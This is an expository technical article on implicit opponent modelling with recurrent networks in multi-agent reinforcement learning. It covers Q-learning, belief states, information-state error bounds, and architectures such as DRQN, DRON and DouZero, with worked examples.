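# Implicit opponent modelling with recurrent networks in multi-agent reinforcement learning

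## What is implicit opponent modelling?

Implicit opponent modelling is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents that share an environment learn by trial and error. An agent using it condenses its recent observations and actions into a short list of numbers, then uses that list and its current observation to choose its next action. Its designers do not specify what the numbers should mean. Reward is the only training signal, so training pushes the numbers to carry information about the other agents only where that information helps the agent earn more reward.

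Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, explain that much early work dealt with competitive games such as chess, and that the term "opponent modelling" is still used for modelling other agents of any kind. An "other agent" is any agent in the environment that the learner does not control. The term covers both partners, whose interests coincide with the learner's, and opponents, whose interests conflict with the learner's.

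### Learning what an action is worth

Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small coordination game in which two agents choose A or B at the same time. If their choices match, both receive a reward of 10, and otherwise both receive 0. Suppose one agent is a learner and the other plays A with probability 0.8. The learner then earns 8 on average from A and 2 from B. If the other agent plays A with probability 0.2 instead, these averages swap, although the rules are the same.

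The learner starts without these figures. It acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In most tasks an action also affects what happens later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. The action value, or Q-value, takes the future into account. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

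$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later is worth 8.1 now.

An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy could simply pick the highest one in every state. Q-learning estimates those values from experience. Each step gives the learner a transition, made up of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. From it the learner computes a target and moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way there:

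$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 10 and the best estimate in the next state is 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 15.4, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 5.14. Computing the target partly from another estimate is called bootstrapping. If the episode ends at that step, the target is just $r$.

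When there are too many states to list in a table of values, deep Q-learning replaces the table with a value network, a neural network that outputs action values. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, but each adjustment also changes the estimates used to compute the target $y$. To limit this, the algorithm usually computes targets with a target network, a copy of the value network whose weights it updates only occasionally.

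Successive transitions also resemble one another. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a spaceship that has approached its landing site from the right for several episodes. A network that trains on those steps in order specialises in approaches from the right and may fail when the ship comes in from the left. A replay buffer reduces this problem. It stores past transitions, usually discarding the oldest when full, and the learner trains on random batches from it, so each transition can be used many times. When Albrecht and colleagues tested this on a simple grid task, learning was unreliable with only a replay buffer or only a target network, but quick and stable with both.

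The transitions in the buffer come from earlier versions of the learner's policy, and learning from another policy's data is called off-policy learning. Q-learning can do this because its target uses the value of the best next action according to current estimates, whatever the old policy did next. However, as Albrecht and colleagues explain, value estimates can diverge when an algorithm combines off-policy data, bootstrapping and a neural network. The network may raise its estimate for an action that the agent never takes, so the agent never gets the experience that would correct it.

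### Why the environment looks unstable

Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of outcomes. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write down what happens to this assumption when others act too. Let $o$ be the joint action of the other agents and $\pi^o$ their joint policy. The transition probabilities that the learner experiences are an average over what the others might do:

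$$\mathcal{T}(s,a,s') = \sum_{o} \pi^{o}(o \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}^{M}(s,a,o,s')$$

Here $\mathcal{T}^{M}$ is the environment's true transition function, which depends on every agent's actions. If $\pi^o$ never changes, the average doesn't either, so the other agents can be treated as part of the environment and ordinary Q-learning is enough. If $\pi^o$ changes, the probabilities on the left change even though $\mathcal{T}^{M}$ does not, and the same holds for rewards. This is called non-stationarity, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it removes the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms.

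Two situations produce it. The other agent may be learning, so its policy changes over time. Or the learner may face different agents at different times, each with a fixed policy. In the second situation, the learner's problem is that it doesn't know which agent it is playing.

He and colleagues built a test of this kind, a soccer game on a six-by-nine grid against a scripted opponent that picked an attacking or a defensive mode at random before each game. A Q-network trained only against the defensive mode averaged 0.504 points per game against that mode and −0.272 against the attacking one. A Q-network trained on the mixture, with the opponent treated as part of the environment, almost matched that specialist against the defensive mode. Against the attacking mode it averaged 0.811, while a network trained only against that mode averaged 0.897. In this game, the single compromise policy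 scored modestly lower than the specialists did against their own modes.

When an agent lacks a fact about another agent, it faces partial observability, meaning that its observation leaves out part of what matters. The standard formal model of this is the partially observable stochastic game. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, define it by the agents, the states, the joint actions, the transition and reward functions, the discount factor and, for each agent $i$, an observation function $Z_i$ that maps the true state to what agent $i$ observes. In their game, two agents compete for food on an eleven-by-eleven grid, each with a limited radius of vision and no view through walls. They argue that the crucial hidden quantity is the opponent's destination, more than its position.

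Lin and colleagues separate two uses of history. An agent may need past observations to work out the current state, and it may need them to estimate how the other agents behave. If the agent can see the full state, it no longer has the first need, but it may still have the second, because the state does not show where another agent intends to go.

### A network with memory

A recurrent network is one way to give an agent a history. It carries a vector, the hidden state, from each time step to the next, and updates it as observations arrive:

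$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the learner's current observation (no longer the others' action), $a_{t-1}$ is the learner's own previous action, and $f$ is a neural network with the same weights at every step. The network turns the history so far into a vector $h_t$, whose size stays the same however long the history grows. A network used this way is called a recurrent context encoder.

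In the coordination game, suppose half of all partners always play A, the other half always play B, and an episode lasts ten rounds with one partner. A learner without memory matches its partner half the time and scores 50 points on average. A learner with memory guesses in the first round, copies the partner from then on, and averages 95. The hidden state only needs to store one number to do this, such as +1 for a partner that plays A and −1 for one that plays B. The example also shows why the update includes the learner's own action. If the observation contains only the last reward, a reward of 10 means the choices matched, but the learner must know its own choice to work out the partner's.

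Plain recurrent networks tend to lose old information because each update rewrites the whole hidden state. Two common designs, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), address this with gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from its input and previous hidden state. In a GRU, one set of gates controls how much of each component to keep or overwrite, and another controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new content. An LSTM also has a separate memory vector, and its gates control what to erase from that memory, what to add and what to output. When the gates leave part of the state or memory almost unchanged, information about a partner from the first round can last for many steps.

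Backpropagation through time trains such a network by treating its sequence of updates as one deep network, with a layer for every time step and the same weights in each layer. It works backwards from the errors at later steps to compute how each earlier update contributed to them, then adds up the resulting weight changes. Practitioners often stop this backward pass after a fixed number of steps to limit computation, which prevents the error signal from reaching earlier steps.

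A recurrent network that learns from replay has to train on sequences of consecutive steps, and each sequence needs a starting hidden state. A saved hidden state goes out of date as the network's weights change, a problem known as recurrent state staleness.

### Explicit and implicit models

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. Building such a function is explicit opponent modelling. In the simplest version, the learner counts the other agent's actions. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes how a player can begin with a prior, update it with each observed action and use the mean of the updated distribution as its model. In the coordination game, a learner that starts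 with one imaginary observation of each action and then sees its partner play A seven times and B once estimates the probability of A as 8/10. It can then calculate an expected payoff of 8 for A and 2 for B. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the estimate approaches the true probabilities as observations accumulate. Counting doesn't work well with hidden information, because a poker player who cannot see the opponent's cards does not know which situation an action should be counted under.

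Neural networks can also make the predictions. Petran and Edelkamp train a transformer, a network that processes a whole window of past observations together, to output a map of where the opponent is probably heading. The training target is the food that the opponent actually reached, which is known once the episode ends. The map is an additional input to the Q-network, which has a separate objective. When both networks began training from scratch, the early maps were little better than noise, and the Q-network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered. Petran and Edelkamp therefore trained the transformer in advance.

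Implicit modelling has no separate objective for modelling the other agent. The encoder's output goes to the value network, and both are trained to reduce the error $(y - Q)^2$. This error is smaller when the hidden state differs between kinds of partner that require different actions, but training does not push the encoder to distinguish partners that require the same actions and lead to the same rewards.

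He and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the agent's goal is to earn reward, not to simulate its opponent accurately. They add that an explicit model may need a prohibitive number of examples before it is useful, and that it is often unclear how to feed its predictions into the policy. But they concede that explicit modelling suits games of incomplete information, where designers know which hidden fact the agent needs. Albrecht and Stone list other advantages of explicit models, which a hidden state does not directly offer: they can serve several planning methods, and people can inspect them more easily.

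The training objective determines whether opponent modelling is implicit or explicit, so a recurrent architecture alone does not make a method implicit. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses an encoder that updates a hidden state from the environment's state and both players' actions, much like the recurrent formula above. Its method is explicit because it then predicts how the other player would respond to each candidate action. LIAM, which *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, is also recurrent, but it is explicit because it learns to model the opponents' observations and actions.

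### Other meanings of "implicit"

The literature uses the word "implicit" inconsistently. Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, use it to refer to a portfolio of prepared responses. They study two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which a player can distinguish about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ situations, far too many to estimate an opponent's habits in each. So they compute a few strong counter-strategies in advance and use the hands played to estimate how much each would win. These estimates, for instance 10, 0 and −5 for three responses, then summarise the opponent. The method does not feed a learned summary of the history into a value network.

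Lin and colleagues use "implicit opponent modelling" to describe centralised critics. A critic is a network that estimates values to guide the training of a policy, and a centralised critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. It learns from the other agents' behaviour during training, but the agents act without it afterwards. Lin and colleagues note that the agents therefore have no explicit means of adapting to unfamiliar opponents. They also class the work of He and colleagues as explicit because its network encodes the opponent's behaviour, although He and colleagues had called it implicit.

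Game programmers have distinguished explicit from implicit models in yet another way, by how the software is organised rather than how it is trained. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) quotes a definition by the researcher Pieter Spronck under which a model is explicit if a specification of the opponent's attributes exists separately from the decision-making.

*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) is closer to the recurrent approach. It applies "implicit" to a network that takes past play as input and adapts to different opponents without changing its weights. Its ability to model them depends largely on how much past play fits into that input, and a longer input requires a larger model and more compute to train. A recurrent encoder instead keeps a fixed-size summary of past play.

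From here on, implicit opponent modelling means conditioning action values on a summary of past play that is learned using only the reward-based loss. This follows He and colleagues, except that the learned summary replaces the hand-made statistics about the opponent that their network, DRON, received. As a next step, they proposed a recurrent network that would learn from the opponent's raw actions.

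## Why can a summary of past play replace a model of the other agent?

An explicit model of the other agent is computed from past play, and in the scheme Lin and colleagues describe, the learner's policy takes the model's output as an input. The learner's action is therefore a function of the history. A network that received the whole history could in principle compute the same action without producing an explicit model.

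However, a recurrent network keeps only a fixed-size summary of past play. There are firm theoretical results on whether a small summary can be enough for choosing good actions, but weaker ones on whether training on reward alone will produce such a summary.

### Turning the game into a single-agent problem

If the learner knows the other agent's policy and this policy never changes, the learner can treat the other agent as part of the environment. The learner then faces a Markov decision process (MDP), a single-agent problem in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future.

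Now suppose that the learner does not know the other agent's policy, which we can label with a type $z$. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) handles this case by making $z$ part of the state. The learner observes the rest of the state but not $z$. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem with fixed rules and a state that the agent sees only in part. If the learner meets different agents in different episodes, the rules no longer appear to change, because the change is now in the value of $z$.

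Zhu and Lin assume that each possible policy depends only on the current state, and they call this a strong assumption. Consider a partner that stops cooperating for good once the learner has cheated it. Its next action depends on an event that the current state may not show. To cover such cases, the hidden state must also include the other agent's memory $m$. Let $u$ be the other agent's action, and let $g_z$ be the rule by which type $z$ updates its memory. The transition probabilities are then

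$$P(s',z,m' \mid s,z,m,a) = \sum_{u\,:\,g_z(m,s,a,u)=m'} \pi_z(u \mid s,m)\;\mathcal{T}^{M}(s,a,u,s')$$

The right-hand side depends only on the current hidden state and the learner's action, as a POMDP requires. For the unforgiving partner, $m$ is a single bit recording whether the learner has ever cheated. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) builds this kind of memory into its interactive POMDP. The hidden state combines the physical environment with a model of the other agent, which includes that agent's observation history.

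The type can be anything that determines the opponent's behaviour. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), it is the opponent's level of rationality, and the learner chooses from a fixed library of policies without knowing that level.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also show that a learner can't adapt to another agent if it treats that agent as fixed noise. In their example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening for the tiger's growl gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. A second agent may also open a door, which resets the tiger's location at random. A learner can represent this agent as a fixed 20% chance of a reset each turn. It then correctly gives less weight to growls it heard earlier, but it can never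 revise the 20%, even if the other agent opens doors constantly or never.

### From histories to beliefs

In a POMDP the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, begin with a solution that is exact but impractical, which is to treat the entire history as the state. Let $\tau_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where the observations include rewards and whatever the learner sees of the other agent's actions. With discounting, the best achievable action values satisfy the Bellman equation

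$$Q^{*}(\tau_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(\tau_{t+1},a') \;\big|\; \tau_t, a_t \,\big]$$

This is the Q-learning target with a history in place of the state. The number of possible histories is a problem. If two agents each choose between two actions, ten rounds can produce $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, different histories.

A belief is far smaller than the full history. It gives the probability of each hidden state given the history, and it is a sufficient statistic, so once the learner has it, the rest of the history cannot improve the choice of action. The expected reward of an action and the probability of each possible next observation are both averages over hidden states, weighted by the belief. Bayes' rule then gives the next belief from the current belief, the action and the new observation, without older data. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore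 have the same expected reward under any future plan. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that this also holds when the hidden state contains a model of another agent.

If the learner sees the state and the other agent's actions, and no type has a memory, only the type remains hidden. The belief update is then

$$b_{t+1}(z) = \frac{\pi_z(u_t \mid s_t)\, b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'} \pi_{z'}(u_t \mid s_t)\, b_t(z')}$$

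and Zhu and Lin's Bellman equation, written for action values, needs only the state and the belief:

$$Q^{*}(s,b,a) = \sum_{z} b(z) \sum_{u} \pi_z(u \mid s) \Big[ R(s,a,u) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}^{M}(s,a,u,s') \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',b',a') \Big]$$

Here $R$ is the learner's reward and $b'$ is the belief after it has seen $u$.

A reinforcement learner usually can't compute this belief, because Bayes' rule requires a list of types, their policies and a prior. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, add that the belief depends on the environment's dynamics, which a model-free learner does not know. Zhu and Lin consider exact planning feasible only for tiny problems, even when all of this is known. But a recurrent encoder has the same form as the belief update, since both compute a new summary from the old one, the latest observation and the latest action.

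### An encoder with one number

Suppose the other agent is equally likely to be type L, which plays Left with probability 0.8, or type R, which plays Left with probability 0.2. The learner earns 1 for matching the other agent's action and 0 otherwise, and only the next reward counts ($\gamma = 0$).

It is convenient to write the belief as log-odds, $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, where $b$ is the probability of type L. Bayes' rule then becomes addition. Type L is four times as likely as type R to play Left, so each Left adds $\ln 4 = 1.386$ to the log-odds, and each Right subtracts the same amount. A single recurrent unit can do this exactly:

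$$h_t = h_{t-1} + 1.386\,x_t, \qquad x_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{after Left} \\ -1 & \text{after Right} \end{cases}$$

With $h_0 = 0$, the belief is $b = 1/(1+e^{-h_t})$. The action values are then $Q(\text{Left}) = 0.8b + 0.2(1-b)$ and $Q(\text{Right}) = 1 - Q(\text{Left})$.

| Lefts minus Rights | Hidden state | Belief in type L | Value of Left | Value of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
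| 1 | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 2.773 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 4.159 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.209 |

After two Lefts the odds are 16 to 1, so the belief is 16/17, or 0.941. The order of play does not matter, and a Right cancels a Left, so Left, Right, Left, Left leads to the same hidden state as Left, Left. In ten rounds the other agent can play 1,024 different sequences, but the hidden state can end at only 11 values, and the learner loses nothing by keeping only the hidden state.

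If training reduces the error in the action values to zero, the hidden state must contain information equivalent to the belief $b$, because the value of Left is different for each $b$.

### What the value loss preserves

The encoder can hold less than a full model of the other agent because differences that never affect reward don't change the value loss. If type L came in two versions, one of which took longer to move with no effect on reward, a full model would distinguish them, but the value loss would not train the encoder to do so.

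Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, proposed a similar simplification for explicit models. Their methods merge models of another agent when the models lead the modelling agent to act the same way, when they lead it to act differently but with equally good outcomes, or when merging them worsens the outcome by less than a set threshold. These methods need a list of models to start from, whereas training with a value loss can produce comparable mergers without one.

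A summary could avoid a lot of computation when the other agent reasons about the learner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi handle this case with nested models, in which a model of the other agent contains a model of the learner, and so on to a chosen depth. With $M$ models at each level and depth $l$, this requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. An encoder trained on reward skips this calculation and needs only cues that predict the learner's return.

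Still, a summary that is sufficient for the present decision may hold too little information for later ones. Suppose the encoder in the Left/Right game kept only one bit, recording which action currently looks better. The bit would be the same after one Left as after three. But if two Rights follow, the better action is Right in the first case and Left in the second, and the bit doesn't distinguish these cases.

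Sinha and Mahajan set out two conditions that rule out this failure. The summary must be enough to compute the expected reward of every action and the probabilities of the summary's next value. A summary that meets both conditions is an information state, and a policy based on it can do as well as any policy based on the full history. The belief and the running count of Lefts minus Rights are both information states, but the one-bit summary meets neither condition. Ordinary value training imposes the second condition only indirectly, through the errors at later steps, where predictions depend on what earlier hidden states retained.

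### The cost of an imperfect summary

A trained encoder will rarely meet these conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore define an approximate information state, which meets them up to small errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the expected reward computed from the summary. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between the true distribution of the next summary and the distribution computed from the current summary. If the distance is total variation, $\delta = 0.01$ means the computed probability of any event is off by at most 0.01.

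Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, apply this idea to recurrent Q-learning, which runs the Q-learning update on the hidden state as if it were the full state. The hidden state is generally not Markov, meaning that older history can still help to predict what comes next, so the standard convergence proof does not apply. They prove that the estimates converge anyway, to a limit $\hat{Q}$, and that this limit satisfies

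$$\big| Q^{*}(\tau_t,a) - \hat{Q}(h_t,a) \big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

With total variation, $\rho$ is the gap between the largest and smallest state values under $\hat{Q}$, which is at most the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$. Acting on $\hat{Q}$ lowers the learner's return by at most twice the right-hand side, which is zero if both errors are zero.

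Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both errors are 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible return is 10, $\rho$ is at most 10, and the learner loses at most 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100 and the bound on the loss can reach 200, so it guarantees nothing unless $\rho$ is much smaller than its maximum. The theorem is most informative when the horizon is short and the summary is very accurate.

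Its assumptions are also some way from practice:

- The sets of states, actions and hidden states are finite, and the learner stores a separate estimate for every combination of hidden state and action.
- The encoder is fixed. Seyedsalehi and colleagues leave the case where the encoder and the values learn together to future work.
- The step size for each estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of times the learner has updated it.
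- The exploration policy visits every combination of state, observation, hidden state and action, with long-run frequencies that do not depend on the starting point.

When the hidden state includes another agent's type, the condition on exploration fails if the learner faces the same agent forever, because the long-run frequencies then depend on which agent it is. Drawing a new agent at the start of each episode removes that dependence.

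The choice of exploration policy can also change the learned action values, because the limit $\hat{Q}$ averages over the true states that the policy visits while the encoder is in a given hidden state. Sinha and Mahajan contrast this with an ordinary MDP, where any policy that keeps trying every action in every state leads to the same limit. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) extends the analysis to learners that also regularise their policies, but it too uses a table of values.

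Convergence may also take a very long time. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that the reduction works in reverse, since a game against one fixed opponent with memory can imitate any POMDP. In the construction, the opponent's action determines the next state at every second step. The opponent remembers the full history, so it can choose that state with the same probabilities that the POMDP would give to the next observation. Learning against unknown opponents is therefore at least as hard as learning in general POMDPs.

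Liu and colleagues measure the difficulty by regret, the reward a learner misses compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In some small games, regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes until that number reaches about $2^H$, where $H$ is the episode length. For 30 steps, that is more than a billion episodes. A similar bound holds even when the opponent picks at random from only $H$ memoryless policies in each episode. The reduction alone therefore does not make a game learnable, although these are worst cases and many practical games are much easier.

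### Where the argument breaks down

Suppose two types of opponent behave identically for nine rounds and then differ in round ten, where a correct match earns 10. The learner's belief in each type stays at 0.5, so it can expect to earn only 5 in that round. An explicit model of the opponent would do no better, because the first nine rounds contain no evidence about which type the learner faces.

Implicit modelling is harder when the evidence comes early. For example, the two types might differ in a small gesture in round one and then behave identically until round ten. A learner that remembers the gesture can expect the full payoff of 10 from either type, so the correct action values in rounds two to nine are the same for both. The value loss in those rounds therefore does not train the encoder to store the gesture. Only the error in round ten does, and if training cuts off backpropagation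 after five steps, that error never reaches the recurrent update in round one that should have stored it. An explicit model trained to predict the type would receive a training signal from round one onwards.

A learner can tell some types of partner apart only by probing them. For example, a learner might play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A quarter of partners always cooperate, and the rest play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. As long as the learner cooperates, the two types behave the same way.

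Zhu and Lin analyse a planner that updates its belief after each move but plans as if the belief would then stay fixed, so it ignores the value of information. Here it cooperates until the last round, defects then, and earns 32. The learner could instead defect in round one, cooperate in round two and watch the partner's reply. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the learner can exploit it for a total of 48. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the learner can return to cooperation, defect in the last round and earn 31. The expected total is 35.25.

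The Bellman equation over histories includes this benefit, so correct action values would favour the test. But these values are hard to learn, because the test helps only if the later policy uses the result, and the encoder learns to keep the result only if exploration has already produced enough tests.

The step of 1.386 in the Left/Right encoder is correct for the partners in the training population, which play Left with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Against a partner outside that population that plays Left with probability 0.6, the hidden state drifts upwards and the value of Left approaches 0.8. The learner picks the right action but overestimates its reward.

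A partner that strictly alternates, starting with Left, lowers the learner's score further. The count is 0 before every odd round, so the learner guesses. Before every even round the count favours Left, so the learner expects Left, but the partner plays Right. Although the partner is perfectly predictable, the learner averages 0.25 per round, half of what random guessing would earn. Exact Bayesian inference over the two original types makes the same mistake, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a type that the prior leaves out. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note a related limit for nested models, which may fail to predict an opponent that reasons at a greater depth.

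A window of recent observations is the standard example of a summary that is not an information state. If the learner keeps only the last three moves and follows the majority, it earns 0.738 per round against type L in the long run, compared with 0.8 if it keeps the full count. A smaller memory can do better than the window if it retains more useful information. With a counter that stops at +2 and −2, the learner earns 0.777, even though the counter has only five possible values and the window has eight possible contents.

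The capped counter also shows how pessimistic the error bound can be. After ten Lefts and four Rights, the counter is at −2. The learned value of Left there is about 0.2, but the true value is about 0.8. The largest reward error is therefore about 0.6, so the bound allows a loss of 1.2 per round, more than the entire reward. The actual long-run loss is much smaller, at 0.023, because such sequences are rare.

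When the memory is too short, the form of the policy can also limit performance. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of cells in which one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent cannot tell all the cells apart, but the correct sequence of actions never changes. A policy that chooses actions by time step can follow this sequence and achieve a discounted return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, while the best fixed, deterministic rule based on the current observation achieves about 4.02. In another example, where observations are of no use, the best fixed rule is random and picks one of two actions with probability of about 0.39. The policy that Q-learning derives from its action values is both fixed and deterministic, so it cannot improve by varying its rule over time or by randomizing. *Periodic agent-state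 based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) addresses the restriction to fixed rules by learning policies that cycle through several of them.

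## How does the recurrent summary enter the action values?

A recurrent encoder produces a vector $h_t$, but the learner needs a value for each action. Some designs compute the action values directly from $h_t$. Others first combine $h_t$ with a separate description of the current state.

### A recurrent layer under the action values

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, started from the deep Q-network (DQN), which had learned to play Atari video games from screen images. In a DQN, convolutional layers detect patterns in the image, a fully connected layer combines them, and a final layer outputs one value per action. The deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) has an LSTM in place of the fully connected layer:

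$$z_t = \mathrm{conv}(o_t), \qquad h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad Q(h_t,a) = w_a^{\top} h_t + b_a$$

Here $w_a$ and $b_a$ are the final layer's weights and bias for action $a$. Each action value is a weighted sum of the components of $h_t$, so $h_t$ must describe the current situation as well as the past. The Q-learning error trains all the layers together.

A DQN receives the last four screens at once, so it can detect motion. DRQN receives one screen at a time and must use its hidden state to do this. Hausknecht and Stone made the task harder by blanking each screen of the game Pong with probability 0.5. In this flickering version, DRQN scored 12.1 on average and the DQN scored −9.9. But across ten flickering games, recurrence brought no systematic improvement, and in flickering Beam Rider the DQN scored 1,686 and DRQN only 618. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that recurrence is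 a workable alternative to stacking screens but not generally a better one.

These games test short-term memory, since a few recent screens usually contain what the agent needs. Evidence about a partner may be much older, too old to appear in a stack of four screens.

The position of the LSTM also affected the score. On Beam Rider, an LSTM directly after the convolutional layers scored 709% higher than the weakest variant, compared with 418% higher when the fully connected layer stayed between them.

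### A separate network for the opponent

In DRQN, a single vector represents both the game situation and the opponent's habits. DRON, the network of He and colleagues, uses separate parts to encode state features as a vector $h^s$ and opponent features as a vector $h^o$.

In the soccer game, the hand-built opponent features include how often the opponent has made each of five kinds of move, such as approaching the agent or retreating to its own goal. They also include its latest move and how often the agent has lost the ball to it. DRON's second test, a quiz game, uses a GRU, but only to process the words of the question. The experiments therefore show how to connect a summary of the opponent to the action values, but not whether a recurrent network can learn that summary.

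He and colleagues tried two connections. The simpler one, DRON-concat, joins the vectors end to end and passes them through further layers $g$:

$$Q(s,a) = g_a\big([\,h^s;\,h^o\,]\big)$$

The other, DRON-MoE, is a mixture of experts. Each of $K$ expert networks computes its own action values from the state, and a gate computes their weights from the opponent features:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, Q_i(h^s,a), \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(W^o h^o + b^o)\big)$$

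The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the Left/Right game described earlier, one expert could value Left at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. If the gate gives the first expert a weight of 0.8, the mixture values Left at $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. This equals the correct value after one Left, with the weights acting as the belief.

The match is exact because only the next reward counts in that game. In longer games, an action's value also depends on what the learner will know later, and therefore on its current belief. The experts receive only the state, so a mixture with one expert per opponent type cannot generally represent this dependence. Concatenation does not have this restriction, but the later layers must learn how the opponent's habits affect each action's value.

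In the quiz game, two players hear a question word by word, and either may buzz in to answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. He et al. took the opponents from the logs of 3,610 human players. As opponent features, they used the number of questions a player had answered, the average point at which the player buzzed, and the player's error rate. The baseline is a DQN that treats the opponent as part of the environment.

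| Network | Soccer, mean reward | Quiz, mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN baseline | 0.616 | 0.95 |
| DRON-concat | 0.660 | 1.04 |
| DRON-concat, also predicts action | 0.672 | 1.34 |
| DRON-concat, also predicts type | 0.669 | 1.25 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.675 | 1.29 |
| DRON-MoE, also predicts action | 0.664 | 1.00 |
| DRON-MoE, also predicts type | 0.672 | 1.29 |

In soccer, nearly all the gain came against the attacking opponent. DRON-concat averaged 0.875 there and DRON-MoE 0.870, compared with 0.811 for the baseline and 0.897 for the specialist. Against the defensive opponent, both DRON models were very slightly worse than the baseline.

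In the quiz, DRON's gain over the baseline was largest against cautious players, who buzzed in the last quarter of the question. Against them, the baseline lost an average of 1.01 points per question, while DRON-concat gained 0.81 and DRON-MoE gained 0.56. The baseline had learned to compete with the majority of opponents, who buzzed much earlier, so it buzzed too soon against cautious players. It buzzed with a wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 19% for DRON-concat.

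In the variants with extra supervision, the opponent network also learns to predict the opponent's action or type, which makes the opponent modelling explicit. The extra supervision helped DRON-concat considerably in the quiz but did not help DRON-MoE in either game. Later recurrent methods, including DRPIQN and LIAM, also learn to make predictions about the other agents.

### An LSTM over the last fifteen moves

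Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *DouZero*, applied a recurrent summary to DouDizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "Peasants" play as a team against a "Landlord". A Peasant thus has both a partner and an opponent, and cannot see either one's cards. The game has 27,472 possible moves, although only some are legal in any given position. DouZero therefore takes a candidate move as an input and outputs a single value for it:

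$$Q(s_t,a) = \mathrm{MLP}\big([\,\mathrm{LSTM}(m_{t-15},\dots,m_{t-1});\; x(s_t);\; x(a)\,]\big)$$

Here $m_{t-15},\dots,m_{t-1}$ are the last fifteen moves by all three players, $x(s_t)$ describes the rest of the visible state, and $x(a)$ encodes the cards in the candidate move. The MLP has six fully connected layers. The LSTM takes the moves in groups of three, so it runs for five steps. DouZero evaluates every legal move this way and usually plays the one with the highest value. Because similar moves have similar encodings, it can also estimate the value of moves it has rarely tried.

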